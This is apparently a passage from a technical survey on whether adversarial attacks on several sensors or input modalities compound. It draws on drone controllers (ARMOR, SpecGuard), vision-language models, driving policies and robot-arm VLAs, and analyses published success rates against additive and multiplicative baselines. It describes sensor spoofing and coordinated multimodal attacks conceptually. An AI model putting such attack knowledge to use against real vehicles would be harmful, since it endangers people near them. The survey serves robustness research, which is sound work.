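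The same arithmetic applies to some deep networks. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse a common design in which a separate encoder processes each modality and a linear layer combines the results. The final scores are a sum of one term per modality, however nonlinear the encoders are. Let $m$ be the correct answer's lead over its closest rival and $\eta_i$ the most that one unit of perturbation to modality $i$ can change that lead. They prove that an attack on modality 1 alone needs a size of at least $m/\eta_1$ to change the answer, while an attack spread over both needs a total size of only $m/\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}$. With $m = 10$ and both $\eta$ equal to 1, these sizes are 10 and about 7.1.

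With separate limits, the same reasoning guarantees the correct answer as long as $\varepsilon_1\eta_1 + \varepsilon_2\eta_2 < m$. Certifying separately that $\varepsilon_1\eta_1 < m$ and that $\varepsilon_2\eta_2 < m$ does not guarantee the correct answer under the joint attack.

### Cross terms

Most policies mix their sensors before the last layer, and then the effects on the output need not add. Let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be a smooth output, such as a commanded speed. Its second-order expansion is

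$$f(x_1+\delta_1, x_2+\delta_2) \approx f + g_1^\top\delta_1 + g_2^\top\delta_2 + \tfrac12\delta_1^\top H_{11}\delta_1 + \tfrac12\delta_2^\top H_{22}\delta_2 + \delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients and the $H$ matrices hold the second derivatives. Applying the four-condition test to the output itself, with $f$ measured under both attacks, minus each attack alone, plus no attack, cancels every term that involves only one sensor. What remains is the interaction

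$$I \approx \delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2$$

Single-sensor tests can measure $g_1$, $g_2$, $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ to any precision, but they give no information about the cross term $H_{12}$. Doubling both perturbations doubles the first-order effects but quadruples the cross term, so a test with mild attacks can miss an interaction that dominates at full strength.

For large perturbations, the exact interaction is the average of $\delta_1^\top H_{12}\delta_2$ over the rectangle between the clean readings and the readings with both sensors attacked. It is therefore at most $\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|$ times the largest value of $\|H_{12}\|$ there, in Euclidean norms. Many networks are piecewise linear and have no second derivatives at their corners, but the four-way difference still measures the interaction. In the braking example, the smaller distance reading is 20 m under both attacks and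 6 m in the other three conditions, so the interaction is 20 − 6 − 6 + 6 = 14 m.

Cross terms arise wherever a network multiplies a quantity from one sensor by a quantity from another. Gating does this directly. Suppose a drone estimates its position as $g a + (1-g) b$, where $a$ comes from satellite positioning and $b$ from a camera. It sets the weight $g$ with a light sensor, because the camera is less useful in the dark. In daylight $g$ is 0.1, so an attacker who shifts the satellite position by 10 m moves the estimate by 1 m. An attacker who makes the light sensor read as if it were night raises $g$ to 0.9, but this alone doesn't move the estimate, because without a position attack, the satellite and camera positions agree. Both attacks together move the estimate by 9 m. The interaction is the change in weight times the change in position, 0.8 × 10 = 8 m.

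Attention, the mechanism that transformer networks use to combine inputs, has two such products. The network computes a query $q$ from one part of the input and a key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ from each of the others. It turns the products $q^\top k_j$ into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the values. When one sensor supplies the query and another the key, false readings in both add a term $\Delta q^\top \Delta k_j$ to the first product. The weight then multiplies the value, as the gate does in the drone example, so a false reading from one sensor can determine how much influence a false reading from another has.

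### Attacks that cancel

A cross term can also be negative, in the sense that it undoes some of the damage. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, has a simple one. It converts the image and the text into vectors $e_i$ and $e_t$, called embeddings, and scores the match by their similarity, which is the product $e_i^\top e_t$ when both have length one. If attacks shift the two by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_t$, and one ignores the rescaling to length one, the score changes by

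$$\Delta_i^\top e_t + e_i^\top \Delta_t + \Delta_i^\top \Delta_t$$

Attacks on the image and on the caption are each meant to move the attacked input's embedding away from the other's. But if both embeddings move in the same direction, the last term is positive and the image and caption still match.

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call the general problem a "1+1<1 effect". They tested CLIP and two models with an extra network that fuses image and text, ALBEF and TCL. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range and replaced one word. They compared attack methods on visual entailment, the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a picture. In that comparison, attacking the image and adding an uncoordinated text attack was less effective than attacking the image alone.

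| Attack on visual entailment | Success against ALBEF | Success against TCL |
|---|---|---|
| image only | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| image and text, uncoordinated | 70.6% | 66.5% |
| image and text, coordinated (Co-Attack) | 79.3% | 76.4% |

Co-Attack, their own method, changes the text first and then uses the altered text to compute the image perturbation. To explain the difference, they measured the angle between the shifts that the two perturbations cause in the embedding. Shifts of length 3 and 2 combine into a shift of 5 if they point the same way, but only 1 if they point in opposite directions, which is less than either alone. In the fused embedding, the angles ranged from 0° to 180° for uncoordinated attacks but were mostly below 90° for Co-Attack.

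But in eight other entailment comparisons, where the attacks targeted the models' internal embeddings, the uncoordinated pair always succeeded more often than either attack alone, so outright cancellation was not the usual result. The pair fell 4 to 9 points short of the multiplicative baseline in all eight, if the success rates count only answers that were correct before the attack. This shortfall may reflect partial cancellation, or the same examples may be vulnerable to both attacks.

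In retrieval, where the model has to find the right caption for a picture, two attacks can instead do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. One uncoordinated pair of attacks on ALBEF pushed the right caption out of the top ten in 43.2% of cases, against 1.1% for the text attack alone and 29.4% for the image attack alone. The additive baseline predicts 30.5%. A threshold effect like the one in the table of margins would explain this, since a caption has to fall far to leave the top ten, and two moderate drops may be enough when one isn't.

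Other studies of images and text also give mixed evidence on whether joint attacks compound. *Band Together* (2026) studies attacks that promote a product to many users of a recommender system. It finds that different groups of users drive the image and text perturbations, so the two conflict and gain little from each other. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers of hateful memes. Altering both image and text caused errors in up to 73% of cases, compared with averages of 45% for image attacks and 30% for text attacks. Because the joint figure is a maximum and the other two are averages, they don't settle whether the joint effect exceeds a baseline.

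An attacker who knows the model can keep the attacks from cancelling each other out, as Co-Attack does. With preset biases, a weak combined effect may mean only that the biases happened to oppose each other.

### The closed loop

The analysis so far covers only one action by the policy. In flight, each action changes the next readings, and what matters is how far the vehicle ends up from its route. If the vehicle and the controller are both linear, and the attacker adds a fixed sequence of errors to the readings, the deviations caused by the separate attacks again add, which engineers call superposition.

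Take a drone that should hover at position 0 and has two position sensors. At each step it corrects a fraction $k$ of the average reading:

$$p(t+1) = p(t) - k\,\frac{y_1(t) + y_2(t)}{2}, \qquad y_i(t) = p(t) + a_i$$

The drone comes to rest where the average reading is zero, at $p = -(a_1 + a_2)/2$. A 6 m error on one sensor moves the drone by 3 m, and the same error on both moves it by 6 m. If the safety limit is 5 m, the drone stays within it under either attack alone but exceeds it under both. The displacements simply add, but if missions are recorded only as safe or unsafe, the result looks like a pure interaction, in which the attacks have an effect only when combined.

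Superposition also determines when two such attacks are harmless together. If one pushes the drone 3 m north and the other 3 m east, the total deviation is about 4.2 m, still within the 5 m limit. Equal pushes in opposite directions cancel. Two 3 m deviations that peak at different times may never add up to 5 m.

The additive result requires the attacker to add errors to the readings. If the attacker replaces readings instead, the error from a joint attack can far exceed the sum of the errors from single attacks, even for a linear drone. Suppose a steady wind pushes the hovering drone by 0.1 m per step, with $k = 0.1$. Without an attack, the drone settles 1 m off target. If one sensor always reads zero, the drone corrects half as strongly and settles 2 m off, which is 1 m farther. If both always read zero, the drone makes no corrections and drifts 0.1 m per step for as long as the attack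 lasts.

Motors saturate at a maximum force, so a vehicle that is unstable without control has a deviation beyond which it cannot recover. Suppose its deviation grows by 20% per step and the motors can correct at most 1 m per step. They can recover from any deviation below 5 m, because 20% of it is less than 1 m. If either of two attacks alone leaves the vehicle 3 m off its route, it returns, since the deviation falls to 2.6 m on the next step and keeps shrinking. If the two together leave it 6 m off, the deviation rises to 6.2 m on the next step and keeps growing, even though the attacks have ended and every sensor reads correctly again. Saturation can also help the defender. If one attack already drives the motors to their limit, a second attack in the same direction adds nothing for the moment.

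Controllers that switch between sensors produce the braking pattern. A drone that changes to its camera when satellite positioning looks wrong survives a false position, and it survives a false camera because it wasn't using it. It has no good option when both are false. (Discarding the sensor with the largest residual is a switch of this kind.)

The physics of flight can make the effects of two attacks on a drone's path compound, even if the policy's commands respond additively to the false readings. A drone's rotors push along its own axis, so thrust $T$ at a tilt of $\theta$ gives a sideways force of $T\sin\theta$. If a false altitude makes a level drone raise its thrust by half, the sideways force is still zero. If a false rotation rate makes it tilt by 30° at hovering thrust, which equals its weight, the sideways force is half its weight. Both errors together give a sideways force of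 three quarters of its weight, which is more than the sum of the two separate forces.

### Training against one attack at a time

Training could in principle remove these weaknesses. The closest theory is about different kinds of attack on a single image. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in a simple setting, one classifier can't resist several kinds of perturbation at once.

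The proof assumes one strong clue that usually equals the correct label, +1 or −1, and many weak clues that are each only slightly correlated with it. One attack changes a few inputs a lot and can reverse the strong clue. The other changes every input by a small amount and can reverse all the weak clues. When the strong clue points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, either group could be the false one, as with the car's readings of 6 m and 20 m. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than guessing. The proof depends on having only two independent groups of evidence, and a third that neither attack can change would break the tie.

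On real images the trade-off was milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on adversarial examples of two kinds and tested them against an attacker who picks the more damaging kind for each image. On MNIST handwritten digits, where the attacker could either make small changes to every pixel or rotate and shift the image, the best classifier was correct on 83.8% of images. A classifier trained only on the pixel changes was correct on 91.4% of images under that attack, and one trained only on rotations and shifts was correct on 94.6% under that one. Across their experiments, making a classifier robust to several kinds of attack usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

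That attacker still uses one kind of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who mixes two kinds in the same image, using at most a share $\beta$ of the first one's limit and $1-\beta$ of the second's. If the full attacks would lower a linear score by $D_1$ and $D_2$, the mixture lowers it by at most $\beta D_1 + (1-\beta) D_2$. This never exceeds the larger of $D_1$ and $D_2$, so mixing two kinds of additive noise gains nothing against a linear classifier. But they proved that a mixture of pixel changes and rotations can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier, because a rotation moves features around instead of adding to them. Consistent with this, mixing pixel changes and rotations cut accuracy on digits from 83.8% to 62.6% in their experiments, while mixing two kinds of pixel noise on small photographs (CIFAR-10) cut it only from 61.1%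 to 58.0%.

When an attacker falsifies two sensors, each has its own limit, and the attacker can use both in full instead of splitting one budget between them. In the earlier example with drops of 7 and 6 points, a mixture could cause a drop of at most 7, while the joint attack causes a drop of 13. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, removed the split by applying full-strength pixel noise to images that had already undergone a full-strength rotation and shift. They reported all four conditions, so the additive baseline in the last column can be calculated from their figures.

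| Images and training | No attack | Noise | Rotation and shift | Both | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worse of the two attacks | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 14.3% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, single and combined attacks | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% | 41.8% |
| MNIST, worse of the two attacks | 99.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 44.5% | 88.3% |
| MNIST, single and combined attacks | 98.7% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 61.7% | 87.1% |

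The two CIFAR-10 classifiers are almost equally robust to each attack alone, so single-attack scores would not have distinguished them. Under the combined attack, the classifier trained on single attacks falls 29 points below the additive baseline, and the other falls about 6 points below it. Part of the gap comes from coordination, because the attacker computed the noise for the rotated image. The experiment also applies two distortions to one image rather than attacking two sensors. Still, it is about as direct a demonstration as the image literature offers that training on single attacks can leave a model vulnerable to the combination.

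Training on combined attacks doesn't fully close the gap between a model's accuracy under one attack and its accuracy under several, and the gap grows as attacks are added. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) trained an ImageNet classifier on sequences of up to six perturbations. Its accuracy was 51.0% under a change of hue, 38.9% under five changes of colour, light and angle, and 11.8% when pixel noise was added to those five. They also found that the order matters. On CIFAR-10, one of their trained models had 32.3% accuracy when all six perturbations came in random order and 21.8% when the attacker optimized the order.

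Much of the later work kept Tramèr and Boneh's original setting, in which the attacker picks one kind of noise per image. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter chose the most damaging kind at every step of the training attack's search instead of once at the end. This raised accuracy against the worst of three kinds of noise from 40.6% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.1% to 58.4% on MNIST. On the same type of test, *RAMP* (2024) reports 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

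The trade-off persists in recent work. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a model already robust to one kind of noise and briefly retrained it against each of 21 attacks. The gains and losses in robustness across all pairs of attacks summed to a small net loss. Training against pixel noise improved robustness to most other distortions, but training against most of those distortions reduced robustness to noise. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from training on several threats, and from the main alternatives, as limited.

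### The reliance hypothesis

If training falsifies only one of a policy's sensors at a time, the policy may learn to identify the sensor that disagrees with the others and rely more on them, which it could not do with a single image. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) describes how a model that takes sound and video still has a clean input when only one is attacked, but has none when both are.

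Training on single corruptions could backfire in the three-sensor example from the estimation proofs. It would favour the middle reading over the average, because the middle reading has no error in any training example. This would remove the single-sensor error but increase the error under two matching false readings from 3.33 to 5.

That real policies learn this is still a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues document a related effect, in which a model comes to rely on one modality during ordinary training and learns little from the others. On a dataset of sounds and videos, attacks on the audio did more damage than attacks on the video, even after three kinds of robust training. But if a policy always depends on the same sensor, falsifying that sensor does most of the damage and falsifying a second adds little, so the attacks don't compound. The reliance hypothesis requires the dependence to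 shift towards whichever sensors still appear reliable.

An experimenter could test this hypothesis by training three copies of one policy for the same number of flights: one without corruption, one with only single corruptions, and one with both single and joint corruptions. The experimenter would then falsify sensor A and measure how strongly each copy's action responds to small changes in sensor B. If the hypothesis is right, falsifying A should increase that response, and the increase should be largest in the copy trained only on single corruptions. To first order, the increase is $H_{12}$ applied to the false reading, so the hypothesis is a claim about how training creates the cross term.

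Such a correlation would not establish the cause. To test for causation, the experimenter could retrain the second copy with a penalty on the growth and check whether the joint loss beyond the baseline shrinks while robustness to each single attack stays about the same. If the excess loss remained, thresholds or the flight dynamics would be the more likely explanation.

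## Experiments with learned drone controllers

The claim that sensor attacks compound in a learned drone controller is based mainly on four success rates in the ARMOR paper. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how ARMOR was trained to handle attacks.

### How ARMOR works

ARMOR has two parts, an encoder and a policy. The encoder, a neural network, condenses the drone's motion into a list of 20 numbers called the latent state. The policy chooses its commands from the latent state alone, without receiving the drone's position or tilt directly, so a false reading can affect it only through the encoder. Dash and colleagues train the two parts in two stages.

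In the first stage, the researchers train an encoder called the teacher in a simulator, where they know which readings are false. Its input includes 12 numbers for the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, along with a description of the attack. The description lists the target sensor, the quantities the attack corrupts, the size of the bias and its duration. The paper's example is "GPS, (x, y, z), (−5, 0, 0), 10", which shifts the first position coordinate by −5.

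The teacher is a variational autoencoder, a network that outputs a mean and a variance for the latent state instead of a single value. Its training favours latent states that preserve the input and identify the type of attack. The variance measures the encoder's uncertainty, so the policy can adjust its commands when the readings are unfamiliar. The policy learns by trial and error from the teacher's latent states, with a reward function that favours approaching the goal and penalises tilting, large jumps in position and abrupt changes of command.

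A real drone receives no description of the attack, so in the second stage the researchers train another encoder, the student, to imitate the teacher without one. The student's input is the drone's estimated state over the last 200 time steps. This history matters because a position that drifts while the velocity stays near zero is suspicious, although neither reading looks wrong in a single time step. Training penalizes differences between the student's latent state and the teacher's, and between the commands the policy would issue from each. The policy itself stays the same as in the first stage, and only the student and the policy run in flight.

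### Single-sensor and zero-shot results

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on a quadcopter flying to randomly chosen goals in the physics simulator gym-pybullet. They falsified five sensors, one at a time, with the biases listed in the earlier table of drone sensors. A mission succeeded if the drone ended within 5 m of its goal. A crash meant that the drone's state exceeded preset safety limits, so a mission could fail without a crash.

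*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) studies a false satellite signal that makes obstacles seem farther from a drone than they are. The drone can still reach its destination after a dangerous flight, so the paper also measures how close it comes to the obstacles.

The ARMOR tests mainly compare ARMOR with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against a second network, the adversary, that learns to make the policy fail. Salehi and Pattabiraman describe the adversary in the original method as applying external forces to the machine's body, but the ARMOR comparison trains RARL on false sensor readings instead. RARL needed nearly 1.2 million time steps to reach the reward that ARMOR's policy reached in under 600,000.

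| Sensor attacked | ARMOR success | RARL success |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 87% | 82% |
| Gyroscope | 83% | 78% |
| Accelerometer | 83% | 80% |
| Magnetometer | 94% | 92% |
| Optical flow sensor | 90% | 83% |

Neither controller crashed in these tests, and RARL was only about 5 points behind on average. The difference was much larger in zero-shot tests, in which the researchers trained each controller on attacks against one sensor and then attacked other sensors.

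| Trained on attacks against | Tested on attacks against | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes | RARL success | RARL crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | gyroscope | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| GPS | gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| gyroscope | GPS | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

ARMOR is clearly the better controller here. Whether the attacks compound is a separate question.

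### Do the paired attacks do more than expected?

Adding an accelerometer attack lowers ARMOR's success from 60% to 50% in one test and from 70% to 55% in the other. The accelerometer-only result is missing, and the closest substitute is the 83% that ARMOR achieved after training that included accelerometer attacks. If this figure also held zero-shot, and success without an attack was close to 100%, the multiplicative baseline would predict 0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 50% for the first test and 0.70 × 0.83 ≈ 58% for the second. The measured rates of 50% and 55% are compatible with little or no interaction.

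The borrowed 83% is probably too high for a zero-shot test, which further weakens the case for compounding. Success under gyroscope attacks fell from 83% after full training to 60% zero-shot, and success under GPS attacks fell from 87% to 70%. If accelerometer success fell in the same proportions, it would be 60% for the GPS-trained controller and 67% for the gyroscope-trained one, and the baselines would be 36% and 47%. ARMOR exceeded both, which would mean that the two attacks in each pair tend to make the same missions fail.

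The table uses the same calculation in reverse to show how little damage the accelerometer attack would have to do on its own for the measured results to count as compounding.

| Pair | Measured success | Accelerometer-only success needed for a multiplicative interaction | Needed for an additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | above 83% | above 90% |
| GPS and accelerometer | 55% | above 79% | above 85% |

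A controller trained without accelerometer attacks would have to do about as well against them as one trained on them to exceed the multiplicative baseline, and better to exceed the additive baseline. These thresholds assume 100% success without attacks, and they fall by 4 or 5 percentage points if the true figure is 95%. On performance without attacks, Dash and colleagues say only that ARMOR flies as well as a conventional controller.

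The crash rates give slightly more support for compounding. The GPS-trained controller never crashed under the gyroscope attack alone, but it crashed in 10% of missions when the gyroscope and accelerometer were attacked together. Accelerometer attacks caused no crashes after full training, but a zero-shot accelerometer attack might cause crashes by itself, as the zero-shot GPS attack did in 5% of missions.

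Chance could explain some of these differences too. The ARMOR paper doesn't give the number of test missions. With 100 missions per condition, the difference between success rates of 60% and 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the first drop might not be real. RARL's success rates are already too close to zero to show an interaction. Its crash rates rise by 15 and 10 points under the pairs, but the paper again gives no figure for the accelerometer alone.

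The zero-shot test is also hard to interpret because both the gyroscope attack and the accelerometer attack are new to the GPS-trained controller. It may do poorly against the pair because each attack is unfamiliar, not because the two are combined. A cleaner experiment would train a controller on gyroscope attacks and accelerometer attacks separately, then test it against both at once. The fully trained ARMOR controller was suitable for this, but the paper reports no test of it against two attacks at once.

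The researchers tested two of the ten possible pairs of the five sensors, and both pairs included the accelerometer. They used one simulated vehicle in one simulator. They didn't measure how the policy's dependence on each sensor changed, so the results can't settle the reliance hypothesis.

### One target sensor per attack

The teacher's description of an attack has a single entry for the target sensor. This suggests that ARMOR may be limited in what it can learn about multi-sensor attacks, but Dash and colleagues do not test this.

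A teacher trained on such descriptions has no example of the right latent state for two false sensors, and neither does the student that imitates it. If the gyroscope and accelerometer are both false, the student might produce the latent state for a gyroscope attack alone. The policy would then compensate for the gyroscope bias but act on the accelerometer bias as if it were real. If the student could handle each attack alone, this failure would be an interaction between the two attacks.

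But the student works from 200 time steps of history, not from the single entry, and 20 numbers are enough to describe two biases if training leads the network to use them that way. The single entry also can't explain much of the zero-shot results, because those controllers trained on attacks against only one sensor, so a second entry would have stayed empty throughout training.

An experimenter could test whether the teacher's single bias entry matters by building a second teacher with a separate entry for every sensor. Both would train on the same mixture of single-sensor and joint attacks. If the second did better only against joint attacks, the single entry would be the likely cause of the first teacher's weaker performance against them.

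### SpecGuard

The same laboratory ran a larger experiment with an earlier controller. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trained a policy to take over from a vehicle's normal controller after an alarm detects an attack. The policy has to obey up to 12 mission rules, such as keeping 5 m away from obstacles and staying inside a boundary. The researchers wrote each rule in a formal language for conditions over time and converted it into a reward that falls gradually as the vehicle approaches a violation. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy broke rules in about 25% of cases even without an attack, but with the gradual reward it broke none in 500 missions.

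SpecGuard handles false readings before they reach the policy. A separate diagnosis step identifies the false sensor, and a model of the vehicle's motion replaces its readings with predictions based on earlier, trusted states. During training, an attack agent chooses which sensor to bias, by how much and for how long, to make the policy fail. The replacement step keeps the errors small enough for this training to work. Without this step, violations rose to 67.9%.

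SpecGuard, a recovery method, was tested on a quadcopter and a ground rover in AirSim, a simulator with realistic city, indoor and countryside scenes. Large, sudden attacks on one of six sensors led to rule violations in 13.5% of cases with SpecGuard, compared with 66.8% to 79.1% with five earlier recovery methods. SpecGuard brought the vehicle within 5 m of its destination in 92.1% of missions. In tests of 20 missions each, a real drone violated the rules in 10% of missions and a real rover in 5%.

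Dash and colleagues exclude multi-sensor attacks from SpecGuard's threat model because they are hard to carry out on a moving vehicle, but they include them in one experiment. In 600 simulated quadcopter missions with simultaneous false GPS and gyroscope readings, SpecGuard failed to prevent violations in 24% of cases, which they describe as almost twice the single-sensor rate.

Two unrelated attacks together would nearly double the violation rate of one alone. If each attack alone leads to violations in 13.5% of missions, the share of missions without a violation under both is 0.865² ≈ 74.8%. The multiplicative baseline is therefore a violation rate of 25.2%, and the additive baseline is 27%. The measured rate of 24% is slightly lower than both.

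The weak point in this comparison is that 13.5% is an average over six sensors and two vehicles, and GPS and gyroscope attacks may be worse or milder than average. The paper's results for individual sensors help, but they can't be ordinary violation rates, because none exceeds 3.33% and the average is 13.5%. They are more likely to be each sensor's share of a total over all the attacked missions.

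On that reading, and if each sensor was the target equally often, an attack on any one sensor causes violations in at most 6 × 3.33% = 20% of the missions that target it. The barometer contributes nothing to the 13.5%, and the accelerometer, magnetometer and optical flow sensor contribute at most 10 points together. GPS and the gyroscope must contribute the remaining 3.5 points or more, so the additive baseline, which is the sum of their separate violation rates, is between 6 × 3.5% = 21% and 40%. The measured 24% exceeds even the lowest value of that baseline by only 3 points, about the margin of error for 600 missions. These bounds also hold only if the quadcopter's violation rates resemble those of the two vehicles together.

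SpecGuard's replacement step may explain why the attacks seem not to compound. If the diagnosis identifies both attacked sensors, neither false reading reaches the policy. An attack that caused the diagnosis to flag an unattacked sensor could have a very different effect, as in the three-sensor example, where two matching false readings make the correct one the outlier.

### False commands instead of false readings

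The clearest sign of compounding in this laboratory's drone experiments comes from ASGARD, the defence against tampering with the policy's commands. Salehi and Pattabiraman falsified each of the four commands alone and then all four at once. These attacks do not alter the sensor readings, so they are only an analogy for attacks on several sensors.

| Command falsified | ASGARD success |
|---|---|
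| Pitch | 95% |
| Roll | 94% |
| Thrust | 97% |
| Overall speed | 94% |
| All four | 67% |

If the success rate without attacks were 100%, the additive baseline would predict 80% and the multiplicative baseline 81%. A lower rate would raise both predictions, so the missing figure can't explain the gap between predicted and observed success. The combined attack was also milder in most respects. It changed every command by at most 1 unit for up to 60 seconds, while the single attacks lasted longer and changed pitch by up to 4 units, thrust by up to 5 and overall speed by up to 15.

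The paper doesn't give the number of missions, but with 100 per condition, the 13-point gap to the additive baseline would be about as large as its margin of error. If the gap is real, flight physics may explain some of it, because thrust and tilt multiply each other to produce sideways force. False sensor readings could trigger this effect by making the policy issue two wrong commands at once.

Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained ARMOR's architecture on these attacks. It completed 23% to 85% of missions with one false command and none with four. The result with four adds little, since the multiplicative baseline predicts a success rate of only 3%.

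### Policies outside drone control

Two studies test attacks on several inputs of reinforcement-learning policies for machines other than drones. *Understanding Adversarial Vulnerabilities and Emergent Patterns in Multimodal RL* (Jalalipour, Justo and Rekabdar, UniReps) tests attacks on a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze. The attacks used the network's gradients to compute small errors in the robot's measurements of angles, velocities or both. Attacking both did the most damage, followed by attacking angles alone.

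The researchers conclude that the damage depends on the share of the input that the attacker controls, and they put velocities at roughly a quarter of it. But their own list of 27 inputs includes 14 velocities, about half the total, and 12 angles. The policy may instead be more sensitive to angles. The researchers report reward curves but no success rates, so neither baseline applies.

The other study, Xiong and Chang (2026) in *STA*, reports collision rates for driving policies attacked in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The policies take a camera image and a list of numbers for speed and planned route. The attack replaces an input with its value from 10 time steps earlier, so each reading is genuine but out of date. At about 30 random moments per episode, Xiong and Chang delayed either one randomly chosen input or both, depending on the condition. They tested policies trained with two standard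 algorithms, PPO and SAC, and one based on DARRL, a method designed to withstand false observations.

| Policy | Collisions without an attack | One input delayed | Both inputs delayed | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

The additive baseline is approximate because Xiong and Chang didn't attack the camera alone or the numerical input alone. They switched between the two at random, so the calculation uses the same single-input rate for both. Each rate comes from 250 episodes, so one collision changes it by 0.4 percentage points. SAC matches the baseline exactly and DARRL exceeds it by two collisions, so neither shows an interaction.

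PPO had 30 collisions with both inputs delayed, compared with a baseline prediction of 3. The prediction is that low because PPO had fewer collisions with one input delayed (10) than with no attack (17), a difference that may be due to chance. The increase from 17 collisions with no attack to 30 with both inputs delayed is only just larger than the margin of error, so the PPO result is only tentative evidence of compounding.

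PPO collided three times as often when both inputs were delayed equally as when only one was delayed. Xiong and Chang attribute the danger of delays to a mismatch between inputs from different moments, but equally delayed inputs agree with each other. The policy may be vulnerable because its information is out of date, whether or not its inputs agree. If so, a check that compares the camera with the other measurements would not catch the more damaging attack.

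The timing of delays mattered more than the number of inputs delayed. Xiong and Chang trained an attacker to choose which input to delay and when, one input at a time. It raised the collision rate to 35.6% for PPO, 18.2% for SAC and 18.6% for DARRL, and it used fewer delays than the random attacks. A driving policy based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text, collided in 2% of episodes both without an attack and with random delays to every input the attacker could reach. Well-timed delays to its camera images alone raised that to 62%.

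A random attack on two sensors can therefore be much weaker than a well-chosen attack on one. Xiong and Chang's trained attacker never delays both inputs at once, so their experiments don't measure how much more damage it could do by delaying both.

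## Experiments with robot arms under paired perturbations

Robot-arm researchers have run the four-condition test that the drone experiments left incomplete, and with far more trials. They mostly test vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many use LIBERO, a simulator with 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Without perturbations, the best VLAs complete over 95% of these tasks.

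### Fifteen pairs of perturbations

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of perturbation in *LIBERO-Plus*. To study combinations, they chose OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a third-person camera and a camera on the arm's wrist. They applied six perturbations singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition.

| Perturbation | What changes | Success under it alone |
|---|---|---|
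| Background | textures of the room and the table | 85.8% |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 82.1% |
| Layout | extra or displaced objects | 71.8% |
| Noise | blur or fog in the images | 71.5% |
| Camera | position or angle of the third-person camera | 57.3% |
| Robot | starting pose of the arm | 39.1% |

The experiments left out the seventh perturbation, a reworded instruction, because the model partly ignores its instructions and so looks more robust to rewording than it is.

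Their measure of interaction is the "compositionality gap". Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no perturbation, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates under each perturbation alone, and $s_{11}$ the rate under both. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives the shares $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{11}$. The gap is

$$\Delta = p_{11} - (p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11})$$

The four shares add up to 1, so multiplying the first term by their sum changes nothing. Most of the products then cancel, which leaves

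$$\Delta = p_{11}\,p_{00} - p_{10}\,p_{01}$$

The compositionality gap is negative exactly when $s_{11} < s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, so it is equivalent to a test of the multiplicative baseline. Its values look small because the formula divides by the sum. For background and camera together, the gap is about −0.016, which corresponds to a shortfall of 12.9 percentage points.

The baselines in the next table use a clean success rate of 97.1%, which Fei and colleagues report for the same model in their main comparison. Using this rate also reproduces their published test statistics for the two pairs discussed below. The pairs that fall furthest below the additive baseline come first.

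| Pair | Measured success | Multiplicative baseline | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| background and noise | 51.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| background and camera | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| background and light | 67.1% | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| layout and background | 57.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| light and camera | 39.7% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| light and noise | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| layout and noise | 44.6% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
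| layout and light | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| background and robot | 30.0% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| layout and camera | 36.0% | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| camera and noise | 36.7% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| light and robot | 29.7% | 33.1% | 24.1% |
| robot and noise | 22.2% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| layout and robot | 24.4% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| camera and robot | 19.1% | 23.1% | −0.7% |

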